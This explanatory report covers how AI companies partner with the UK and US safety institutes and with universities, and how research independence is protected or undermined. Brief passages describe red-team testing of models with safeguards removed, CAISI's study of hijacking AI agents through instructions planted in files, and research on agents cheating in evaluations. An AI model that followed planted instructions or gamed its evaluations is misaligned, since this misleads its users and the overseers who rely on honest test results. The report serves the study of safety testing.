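# How AI companies partner with governments and universities on safety research, and how independence is protected

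## What the partnerships are and what independence means

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Researchers test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also work on alignment, which means trying to make a system pursue the aims that its makers and users intend. Others build safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, or study control, which means limiting the damage a system can do if its aims turn out to be wrong.

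Four kinds of organisation do AI safety research. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have their own safety teams. National government institutes test models and advise ministers. University researchers work mostly with grant money. Some nonprofits and small firms specialise in evaluation, which means running structured tests on a model and reporting how it behaves.

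The British and American institutes have both changed their names. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has over 100 technical staff and is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. NIST's page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. That wording follows a September 2026 order, which Tom's Hardware described in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence' instead of artificial intelligence*. This report calls the American institute CAISI throughout.

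A partnership here means any arrangement in which an AI company gives one of these outside groups money, access, computing power or staff for safety research. Companies and governments usually sign a memorandum of understanding, which states how they intend to cooperate but typically creates no legally enforceable duty. Such agreements often provide for pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before the company releases it. CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST.

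Companies fund universities mainly through gifts and sponsored research agreements. A gift comes with no contracted deliverables, while a sponsored research agreement pays for a defined project and sets terms on ownership, confidentiality and publication. Some donors instead pay into a pooled fund, and a separate body chooses the recipients. The Alignment Project, a grant programme led by AISI, works this way. Companies also give compute credits, which are free or discounted use of their models or machines. The most recent arrangement is the embedded evaluator, a member of an outside organisation who works inside the company with access close to an employee's.

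### Why outsiders need the companies, and what the companies get

The newest models run on computers that the companies control, so an outsider can pay to query a released model but needs the company's consent to inspect its inner workings, test it with its safeguards off, or see it before launch. This limits the testing programme that New York State launched at Binghamton University in November 2026. More than 80 scientists will contribute, with computing power from Empire AI, a $500 million public-private partnership, but the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly, as Engadget pointed out in *New York will independently test AI models*.

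Few universities have even that much computing power. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes how data, computing power and engineering talent have shifted from universities to private laboratories, leaving academics struggling to reproduce or contest the laboratories' claims. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) notes that technology companies' research budgets are also far larger than those of the best-funded academic labs.

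Governments also have an incentive to accept resources from AI companies. In October 2026 the UK committed £165 million to a biosecurity initiative, and OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in model credits to support it, as Eastern Eye reported in *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The companies' contribution could therefore exceed the public funding if the credits are valued at the prices the companies set.

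Researchers can partly avoid the need for a company's permission by studying open-weight models, which some developers release with trained parameters that anyone can download. CAISI has assessed several Chinese models of this kind. However, open models lag behind the leading closed ones, and new models arrive every few weeks. On cyber tasks, the AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

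In return, companies get expertise, because both institutes work with defence and intelligence bodies that probably know more about weapons than any AI company does. Companies also get recruits, because grants and joint projects bring them into contact with doctoral students and young evaluators.

Credibility matters at least as much. Research that a company does on its own product looks less legitimate than outside research, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues observe. Supporting academics lets the company borrow some of their standing while keeping some control over what they study. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, complains that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies selected. Few test reports carry an outside name, which makes such a name more valuable to a company.

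A company already working with CAISI or AISI can also make its case early on future rules. NIST describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government and has assigned it to help industry write voluntary standards. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to 10 Downing Street's release *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*.

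Industry has lobbied for more funding for the government bodies that test its models. In *Budget Bytes* (2026), the British trade body techUK counted extra money for AISI as a win because techUK had asked for it, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to fund CAISI better. A company might want a tester people trust because it believes its models are safe, or because voluntary testing could make binding rules look unnecessary. Either motive would lead to the same lobbying, so the lobbying does not show which one a company has.

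### The five parts of independence

Independence means that researchers can choose questions, reach conclusions and publish them without the company under study being able to stop or punish them. A university group lacks independence in this sense if the company could end its grant over an unfavourable paper, even if the company has never interfered and all the group's results are sound. Similarly, a conflict of interest is any financial or personal tie that could bias a researcher's judgement, whether or not it does.

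Independence has five parts, and a researcher can have some of them without the others. On each one a company can apply pressure without altering a single result:

- Who pays. A company can renew the grants of researchers whose conclusions suit it and let the other grants lapse.
- Who controls access. A company can show an unreleased model to a friendly team and leave a critical one to wait for the launch.
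- Who chooses the question. A company can offer data that will support one study and withhold the data that another would need.
- Who decides on publication. A company can stretch out its review of a report until a newer model has replaced the one that the report describes.
- Who employs the people. A company can recruit from the groups that test it, so that every evaluator there knows a well-paid job may depend on staying on good terms.

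AI evaluators already work under some of these conditions. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted the work of independent evaluation firms, yet the companies can limit those firms' access and do without their evaluations, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). Public funding does not remove this dependence. Taxpayers fund AISI, but it still relies on companies for what its website calls "priority access to top models".

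Social media research has a longer record, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues draw most of their evidence from it. For a large study of the 2020 US election, Meta worked with two academic leads who already had ties to the company. The leads could pick their team only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta data-sharing project, and Meta had to approve every experimental design. The independent rapporteur who observed the process called it "independence by permission". In a later project, four labs will receive data on teenage users of a Meta platform, but they may not ask which posts those teenagers saw, so they won't be able to detect harm from particular kinds of content. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete all the data they had gathered or pay $42,000 a month.

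How far the Meta example applies to AI is partly a matter of judgement. Anyone who can pay for access can question a released chatbot, whereas no outsider can reconstruct what millions of people saw in their feeds. Unreleased models are closer to the Meta case, because outsiders see only what the company decides to show them.

### Bias in results and bias in the agenda

Company influence can distort research in two ways, which call for different remedies. One is bias in results, where a study's answer to a given question favors the company. This can happen without fraud, because every study requires choices and some make a favorable answer more likely.

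Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example of how statistical standards differed between Meta's studies. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if there were no effect, so a lower threshold makes a stricter test. When Meta's own researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being, they accepted results with p below 0.1. When Meta and its academic partners looked for possible harm in the 2020 election, they corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, which made the test stricter. One of the election studies measured a 2.6 per cent reduction in votes for Donald Trump after people left the platform. The p-value was 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after it. The researchers treated the effect as not significant, although the corrected value was still below the 0.1 threshold used in the well-being study.

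Correcting for testing many outcomes is good practice, and the academics had sound reasons to do it. The problem appears only when the studies are read together, because the test for benefits was lenient and the test for harms was strict.

A company can bias a field's research agenda by choosing whom to fund, even if every study it funds is correct. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection". The company funds honest scientists whose methods and interests already suit it, and doesn't interfere with their work. The money helps them publish, which helps them win promotion, and in time they edit journals and review other people's papers. A related tactic is to fund research that is true but distracting. Coca-Cola has paid for extensive research on inactivity as a cause of obesity, which it may well be, but this research draws attention away from sugar. The counterpart in AI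 would be many sound, company-funded papers on how users misuse chatbots, and very few on whether the company should have released those chatbots.

The usual safeguards in science protect the results of research. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data, makes it harder to hide an unwelcome finding. A contractual right to publish does the same, and replication can expose an error. None of these safeguards shows which studies were never carried out. Detecting a skewed research agenda would require comparing the questions researchers study with those they would have studied under different funding, which can only be estimated.

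People can also see bias where there is none. Company staff often notice a problem before anyone else, so the question a company wants answered may be the one that most needs an answer. Some of the research would not happen without company money or data. For roughly this reason, Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want to separate industry and universities completely, despite their criticism.

### Independence from companies and independence from ministers

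A government institute can be free of company money and still answer to politicians, who set its budget and remit and appoint its head. The short history of the national institutes shows that dependence on politicians is a separate problem from dependence on companies.

The UK set up the world's first publicly backed AI safety institute in November 2023 (GovInsider, *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*), and the US founded its own the same month. By late 2024, the two institutes were testing models together before release, and the US had convened the first meeting of an international network of such institutes. At that stage, the obvious worry was that companies did not have to hand over anything.

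In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, gave AISI its present name. The UK government said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on serious risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* described a significant departure from the original mandate. Either way, a minister announced which subjects the institute would not focus on, without any company having to ask.

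The American change went further. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute CAISI in June 2025, saying "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in Investing News Network, *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*). According to NIST, CAISI's duties now include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The same small office therefore examines American companies' models and defends those companies' interests abroad.

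By November 2026 CAISI had no permanent head. The Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the centre might soften its findings to suit the industry, which would give companies influence through political control. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. The AP also reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. That needs some qualification, because NIST's news list includes guidance on handling incidents during AI training, issued under the centre's newest name.

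In Britain, by contrast, the government announced another £120 million for AISI in October 2026. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, made public a letter the institute had sent him about the growing risks of AI. AISI wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

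An institute that relies on companies for access had publicly called their safety methods inadequate to what may be coming. This is some evidence of independence from companies, though not all of them will have minded. On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The criticism is weaker evidence of independence from ministers, because Burnham wanted the letter published and used it to argue for an international agreement. The episode doesn't show what would happen to a finding that a prime minister preferred to keep quiet.

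## Testing and research agreements between companies and national institutes

A memorandum of understanding between a company and CAISI or AISI usually sets only general terms, and the company then supplies models as they become ready. CAISI's agreement with OpenAI is the example used here because NIST has publicly described most of the steps.

### From signature to results

CAISI signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. OpenAI had therefore promised access in general terms but still had to choose whether to hand over each model.

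CAISI's staff need permission to attack the models they receive. A customer who tries to jailbreak a model, which means tricking it into ignoring its safeguards, usually breaks the company's terms of service. CAISI's memoranda waive those terms, as NIST (2026) explained in slides for its advisory committee. Companies also frequently send CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers want these versions because a filter can hide information that a model could provide. If a model refuses to answer a question about a pathogen, testers learn that the filter worked on that question, but not how much help an attacker would get after bypassing it.

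CAISI then runs the tests. Some are automated and measure general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. Others check for skills in hacking, chemistry and biology that someone could use to cause harm. For these, CAISI can draw on the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts that it chairs, with members from agencies including the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Energy and Homeland Security.

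CAISI's work on AI agents shows what a test can involve. An agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own, such as reading email and editing files. An attacker can try to hijack one by planting instructions in material it will read. CAISI built a replica of Google's office software to study these attacks and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It also built an evolutionary search program, which tries many attacks and develops new ones from those that work best. CAISI measures how much searching it takes to break each model. It considers this a better guide than standard security benchmarks, which often overstate a model's safety against an attacker who adapts.

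The company receives the results in confidence so that it can improve its safeguards. In 2024 the American institute planned to give this feedback in close collaboration with AISI. NIST calls the changes that follow "voluntary product improvements", so OpenAI can fix a flaw before launch or launch with the flaw in place. NIST's descriptions mention no duty on either side to publish, and some of the models CAISI has tested were still unreleased when NIST counted them, so a test can take place without the public learning of it.

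CAISI has since renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary and the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan. NIST hasn't said which terms changed, but it now describes the purpose of the agreements differently. In 2024 it wrote about evaluating safety risks and finding ways to reduce them. When it announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it wrote mainly about national security, and said the agreements would also help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". The new agreements support testing in classified environments, and the public is even less likely to see the results of those tests.

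Outsiders can't compare the old terms with the new ones, because NIST announced both sets of agreements in press releases without attaching the texts. The US testing framework of August 2026 is also unpublished.

### What the British memoranda promise

The UK has been more open. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published memoranda with three AI companies in 2025. All three are short and contain fewer commitments on testing than their prominence might suggest.

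The first was DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (February 2025). Its one sentence on AISI commits the parties to continue their research collaboration on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. It doesn't mention access to unreleased models. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025) is looser. Cooperation under it "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI, and the two sides may explore joint safety research.

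Only the December agreement, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), mentions access to models. Google DeepMind is to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models", and the memorandum runs for 36 months. It doesn't define "priority", so Google DeepMind could give AISI access to a model a month or a day before launch and still comply.

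All three memoranda state that they are voluntary, are not legally binding, and don't affect any binding agreements between the parties. AISI may therefore have separate, unpublished contracts with these companies, for example on confidentiality.

Most of each memorandum concerns other matters. Anthropic and the government planned to explore AI tools that help citizens find official information and services. OpenAI was to help identify ways to deliver the government's AI infrastructure plans. Google DeepMind and Google Cloud would explore a "Gemini for Government" offer, and Google DeepMind would try to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum.

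DSIT is responsible for the institute that tests these companies' models, and it also wants the companies' products and investment. If AISI found a serious fault in a model that DSIT hoped to use across government, the finding would embarrass the department as well as the company. The Google DeepMind memorandum addresses conflicts of interest in procurement by providing that taking part gives Google no advantage or disadvantage when it competes for contracts. It has no similar clause for testing, such as a promise that the rest of the cooperation will continue whatever AISI finds. The memoranda therefore offer AISI little protection against pressure from DSIT, though none of this is evidence that DSIT has ever applied any.

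AISI and Google DeepMind announced a second memorandum on the same day, this one about research. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, set out its contents on the company's website. Google DeepMind will share proprietary models, data and ideas with AISI, and the two will publish joint reports. They chose three topics:

- Monitoring a model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Researchers hope to use it to see how a system reaches its answers.
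- Socioaffective misalignment, in which a model follows its instructions correctly but still behaves in ways that are bad for the user's wellbeing.
- The effect of AI on the economy. The researchers will simulate real work tasks, have experts score them, and use the results to help predict long-term effects on jobs.

These are reasonable subjects, and the second could well produce findings that Google DeepMind dislikes. Joint work may also be the only way for AISI to study some of them properly, since companies don't always show outsiders a model's full reasoning. But AISI gives up some independence, because it shares the choice of questions with a company whose models it tests, and a joint paper normally needs the agreement of all its authors. If Google DeepMind's researchers wouldn't sign a conclusion, AISI would have to publish it alone, and the company's account doesn't make clear whether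 the memorandum lets AISI do that with data the company supplied.

The table sets out the main terms of each agreement, as far as they are public.

| Agreement | Models and research | Legal force | Money | Publication | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and Anthropic, February 2025 | Continued research with AISI | Not binding | No terms | No terms | Public |
| UK and OpenAI, July 2025 | Possible information sharing and joint research | Not binding | No terms | No terms | Public |
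| UK and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" for AISI | Not binding, 36 months | No financial commitments | No terms | Public |
| AISI and Google DeepMind research, December 2025 | Shared models, data and ideas | Not stated | Not stated | Joint reports | Company summary only |
| CAISI with Anthropic and with OpenAI, August 2024, later renegotiated | Major new models before and after release | Not binding when signed | Not stated | Confidential results to the company | Official summary only |
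| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Testing before and after release, other research | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Official summary only |

None of the public texts or summaries mentions a fee for testing. The institutes apparently cover their own costs, and the companies supply the models. This helps independence because neither institute would lose income by publishing a bad result. However, an institute that did so might lose early access to the company's next model, and the public terms don't rule that out.

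### The NIST AI Consortium

CAISI has testing agreements with only a few developers. A much larger group of companies, universities and nonprofits works with NIST through its AI Consortium to develop ways to measure AI systems. NIST announced the consortium in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and it had more than 290 member organisations by March 2026. In May, NIST widened the consortium's aims, gave it its present name and invited new members. NIST expected work to resume fully in August, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs*.

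Each member signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a standard contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and an outside organisation. Members contribute expertise, products, data or models. US law lets the government contribute staff, equipment and facilities under a CRADA, but not pay the other party. When NIST reopened the consortium, it said that it screens applicants and selects from those with relevant technical abilities on a first-come, first-served basis. The member's agreement must name everyone who takes part, even those who help only informally.

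The consortium's six task groups work on methods that others will use to evaluate commercial products. The consortium doesn't evaluate those products itself. One group writes early drafts of testing standards, which then go to standards bodies led by the private sector. Another looks for gaps in the science of evaluation, and a third writes templates for documenting datasets, models and tests. The other three cover how to rate AI risks, chemical and biological security, and the weaknesses of language models when intelligence analysts use them.

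A developer that helps write a testing standard can influence what later tests measure, even if it has no part in running them. But developers know a great deal about how their systems fail, and the universities and nonprofits in the consortium can argue against a standard that would be too easy to pass. How well they can do this probably depends on how many staff each member can spare for meetings, which favours large companies.

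The amended agreement also limits members' public statements about the consortium to a short approved text. Members may reshare announcements on social media only if NIST was the original source. A member that wants to publish an opinion article should send the draft to NIST, whose staff will "review and clear the request" with the press office.

The scope of the rule on articles is unclear. If it covers only articles about the consortium, it is a modest restriction, common in joint projects. If it covers any article about AI testing, a university researcher would need the government's approval to criticise government policy in a newspaper. NIST's guidance doesn't mention research papers, so members may be free to publish those as usual. In either case, the restriction comes from the government rather than a company.

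### What the testing has produced

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, which shows that companies do supply their models. That total leaves open how long CAISI had for each test, and whether any test led a company to change or delay a launch.

CAISI has published much more freely about Chinese models than its confidential agreements with American companies would allow it to publish about theirs. Its slides from March 2026 list two reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and present evidence that Chinese models are more vulnerable to hijacking than American ones. Politics explains part of this, because the AI Action Plan calls for NIST to evaluate Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish the results where appropriate. Access may also explain some of it, because DeepSeek's models are open-weight and CAISI would not lose access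 to them by criticising the company.

The pattern has exceptions. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI has also published research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations.

AISI has a stronger public record on its partners. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. In August and September 2026, AISI published unflattering findings about models from companies that give it access, so a voluntary agreement evidently doesn't prevent it from publishing criticism. It is harder to know whether AISI has held back other findings, since only the institute and the company would be aware of them.

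### How AISI lost and regained access in 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a limited set of approved partners, without testing by AISI. This was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, explained the gap in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business and science. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic told AISI only what it told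 everyone else.

A possible reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan's (2026) summary, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said this was "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

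Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied. When it announced Mythos 5.1, the company had said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. Anthropic and OpenAI had both launched other new models on 22 September, and neither company confirmed whether AISI had tested them.

Britain had some reason to expect better treatment. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*, the two governments had agreed to advance the partnership between CAISI and AISI, including by "improving understanding of the most advanced model capabilities". That commitment didn't stop the request. The "priority" access in the Google DeepMind memorandum could be just as fragile. Google DeepMind began in London, but the party to the memorandum is Google LLC of Mountain View, California, so the official's reasoning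 would apply to that company too.

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but didn't list the others, as The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted. Ministers had never confirmed that AISI's loss of access went beyond Mythos 5.1, and Narayan didn't say whether AISI had since received that model.

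The US had reversed its policy, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the change, while he credited a recent summit with King Charles III that had brought ministers and technology executives together. AISI therefore regained access through diplomacy, since the memoranda gave it nothing to enforce. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

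Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. It was longer for Anthropic's models, because Mythos 5.1 had launched more than three weeks before Politico's report. Even a short gap matters when the access is meant for testing models before launch. AISI can test a model later, but by then people are already using it, and the company has less reason to wait for the results.

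The press reports attribute the dispute to American policy, and none suggests that a company was punishing AISI for its published findings. The episode shows a different weakness in the British arrangement, which is that AISI's access depends on the consent of the company and, in practice, of the company's home government.

### Voluntary access and legal powers

The strongest evidence for voluntary agreements is that they produced results quickly. Isaac and Larter point out that Google DeepMind has worked with AISI since the institute was founded. Parliament would have needed much longer to pass a law. Agreements are also easier to change than statutes, and NIST says it drafted CAISI's latest ones to be flexible enough to respond to rapid advances in AI.

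Trust is the other main argument for voluntary testing. Mint's *White House wants US review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reported that de Zoete wrote in his September letter that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent jumps in capability across the industry. Companies have given the institutes more than a right of access alone would require, including models without safeguards. If the law required testing, a company might supply only what the law demanded, and its engineers might be slower to tell testers where they think a model is weak, especially if the answer could lead to a fine.

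The case for legal powers rests partly on the events of September. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, had already been taking evidence on AI safety, and it reported in November. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee praised AISI's work but listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's safeguards. It wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action "when public and company safety assessments differ".

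Even when access works perfectly, AISI could find a model dangerous and tell the company, and the company could still launch it. Developers told the House of Commons select committee that they wouldn't release unsafe models. However, they use different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their models meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

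The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or prohibit a launch. AISI would continue to provide technical evidence. Separating the two bodies would partly address the concern about trust, because AISI's scientists could keep working closely with companies while the regulator gave the orders. But companies would know that anything they told AISI might reach the regulator.

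A British law might have helped in September, when the White House reportedly made a request, because a company with a legal duty to AISI would have had a good reason to refuse. A formal American ban would have been harder to refuse, because an American company facing conflicting orders from the two governments would probably obey its own. Earlier in 2026, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, Bloomberg reported. The committee notes that most of the leading developers are headquartered in the US and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction.

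The EU's AI Act of 2024 already lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks. The Commission can do this when a company's documents are not enough to judge whether it is following the law, or to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to examine it. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its power to impose these fines took effect in August 2026.

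Under these powers the Commission, unlike AISI, can penalise a company that refuses. But the powers are better suited to investigating a particular concern than to routinely testing every major model before launch. They also apply only to companies that place their models on the EU market. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the Commission would probably have struggled to demand access to the model too. A government with a large market can make access to its customers conditional on testing, but this gives it little leverage over a model that the company offers only in its home country.

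Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on early access. They want it to help British testing firms grow, partly by developing Inspect, its free evaluation software, into an industry standard. They also want it to lead research in neglected areas, such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. This work would survive another dispute with Washington, but it wouldn't replace pre-release testing, because AISI would still need access to the models.

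The government has so far kept to the voluntary approach. At the end of November, Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Under the international agreement he wants, independent experts could check how developers manage risks. The announcement included no new British power to make a company hand over a model.

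## Budgets, legal standing and political control of the institutes

To contradict a company that it relies on for access to models, a public institute needs its own budget, large enough to pay for tests the company won't help with and for salaries that keep experts from leaving for the companies. It needs a basis in law, so that a minister can't redirect its work just by making an announcement, and a director whom ministers can't dismiss over an unwelcome result. It also needs a right to publish its findings, without which a legal right to test models would be of little use.

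AISI has money and publishes a good deal, but it has little legal protection. CAISI is weak on all five counts. Between April and July 2026, it lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish.

### How much money they have

In November 2026, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from earlier that year, gives CAISI about $15 million for 2026 and AISI almost six times as much, or a little under $90 million. The two AISI figures are roughly consistent. The CAISI figures differ because Transformer's includes $5 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. This is half of a two-year loan and makes up a third of CAISI's money for 2026.

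The £120 million the British government promised AISI in October should widen the gap, though by how much depends on how many years the money has to last.

AISI also has more than three times CAISI's staff, and the difference may show in the safety documents that companies publish with new models. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer. However, CAISI may have found flaws that nobody made public.

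An institute that can't afford much computing power, or enough engineers to build its own tests, has to rely more on what the companies offer. If it runs on public money, the people who set its budget can also use that money to punish it, so its legal position matters.

### Legal standing, directors and pay

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick remade the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI by announcement, at President Trump's direction (NIST, 2025). No act of Congress sets out CAISI's duties, and neither federal agencies nor AI companies have to act on its findings.

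The effect was visible when the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI is part of that department and seems to have tested one of the models days earlier. Its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do but, as far as Transformer could establish, no briefing from him led to the decision. The outcome depended on a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

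AISI has no stronger basis in law. It is a directorate of DSIT, so ministers can reorganise it without asking Parliament, as Peter Kyle did when he changed its name and narrowed its remit. No statute establishes the institute or gives its director protection beyond ordinary employment rights. AISI's advantage is that the rest of government appears to listen to it. Transformer cites its work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the role of Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, as the prime minister's adviser on AI.

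As an adviser to the prime minister, Leung can make sure he hears a worrying result, but her double role may also make it harder for her to publish one that embarrasses him. Critics of CAISI likewise worry that its ties to the White House limit its independence. In Britain, at least, the public knows who holds both jobs.

The effect of pay is harder to judge. Neither government can match what the leading AI companies pay, and AP reports departures from CAISI. But CAISI has kept its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, so salary isn't the only thing that keeps people there. Transformer suggests that a secure legal footing might help CAISI attract more people like him.

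Canada has separated research from the ministry. CIFAR (the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research), a charity, runs the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which shares CAISI's initials. The programme had sixteen projects by February 2026 (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The four newest each receive computing resources and 165,000 Canadian dollars for one year, with a possible second year. Their leaders work at the universities of Toronto and Alberta. A minister who disliked their findings couldn't dismiss the researchers and would have to go through CIFAR to stop their grants.

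Governments and companies can still influence the work under this arrangement, because CIFAR receives support from corporations and from the governments of Canada, Alberta and Québec. The new projects also differ from AISI's work in that they develop theory and methods, such as ways to estimate the likelihood of failures too rare for ordinary testing to reveal. Researchers can do much of this without a company's permission, but a government can't use it to determine whether an unreleased model is safe to launch.

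The scores below are judgements from the public evidence, not official ratings.

| Condition | AISI | CAISI | Canadian research programme at CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own budget | Strong: about $80–90 million a year | Weak: $10 million a year, plus a loan | Partial: public and private money through a charity |
| Basis in law | Weak: part of a ministry | Weak: set up by ministerial announcement | Partial: CIFAR is a separate charity |
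| Protected director | Weak: no statutory term | Weak: two departures in 2026 | Partial: co-directors sit outside the ministry |
| Right to publish | Partial: publishes criticism, but has no legal guarantee | Weak: officials halted most reports | Fairly strong: researchers work at universities |
| Pay that retains experts | Partial: over 100 technical staff | Weak: small staff and recent departures | Partial: universities employ the researchers |

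### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run CAISI, then replaced him within days. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction, but gave no more specific reason (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, in the conservative Daily Signal).

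Other accounts link Burns's removal to Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked at Anthropic. A Wall Street Journal report, also published by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, says the White House abruptly asked him to resign. Some officials felt the request stemmed from the feud with Anthropic.

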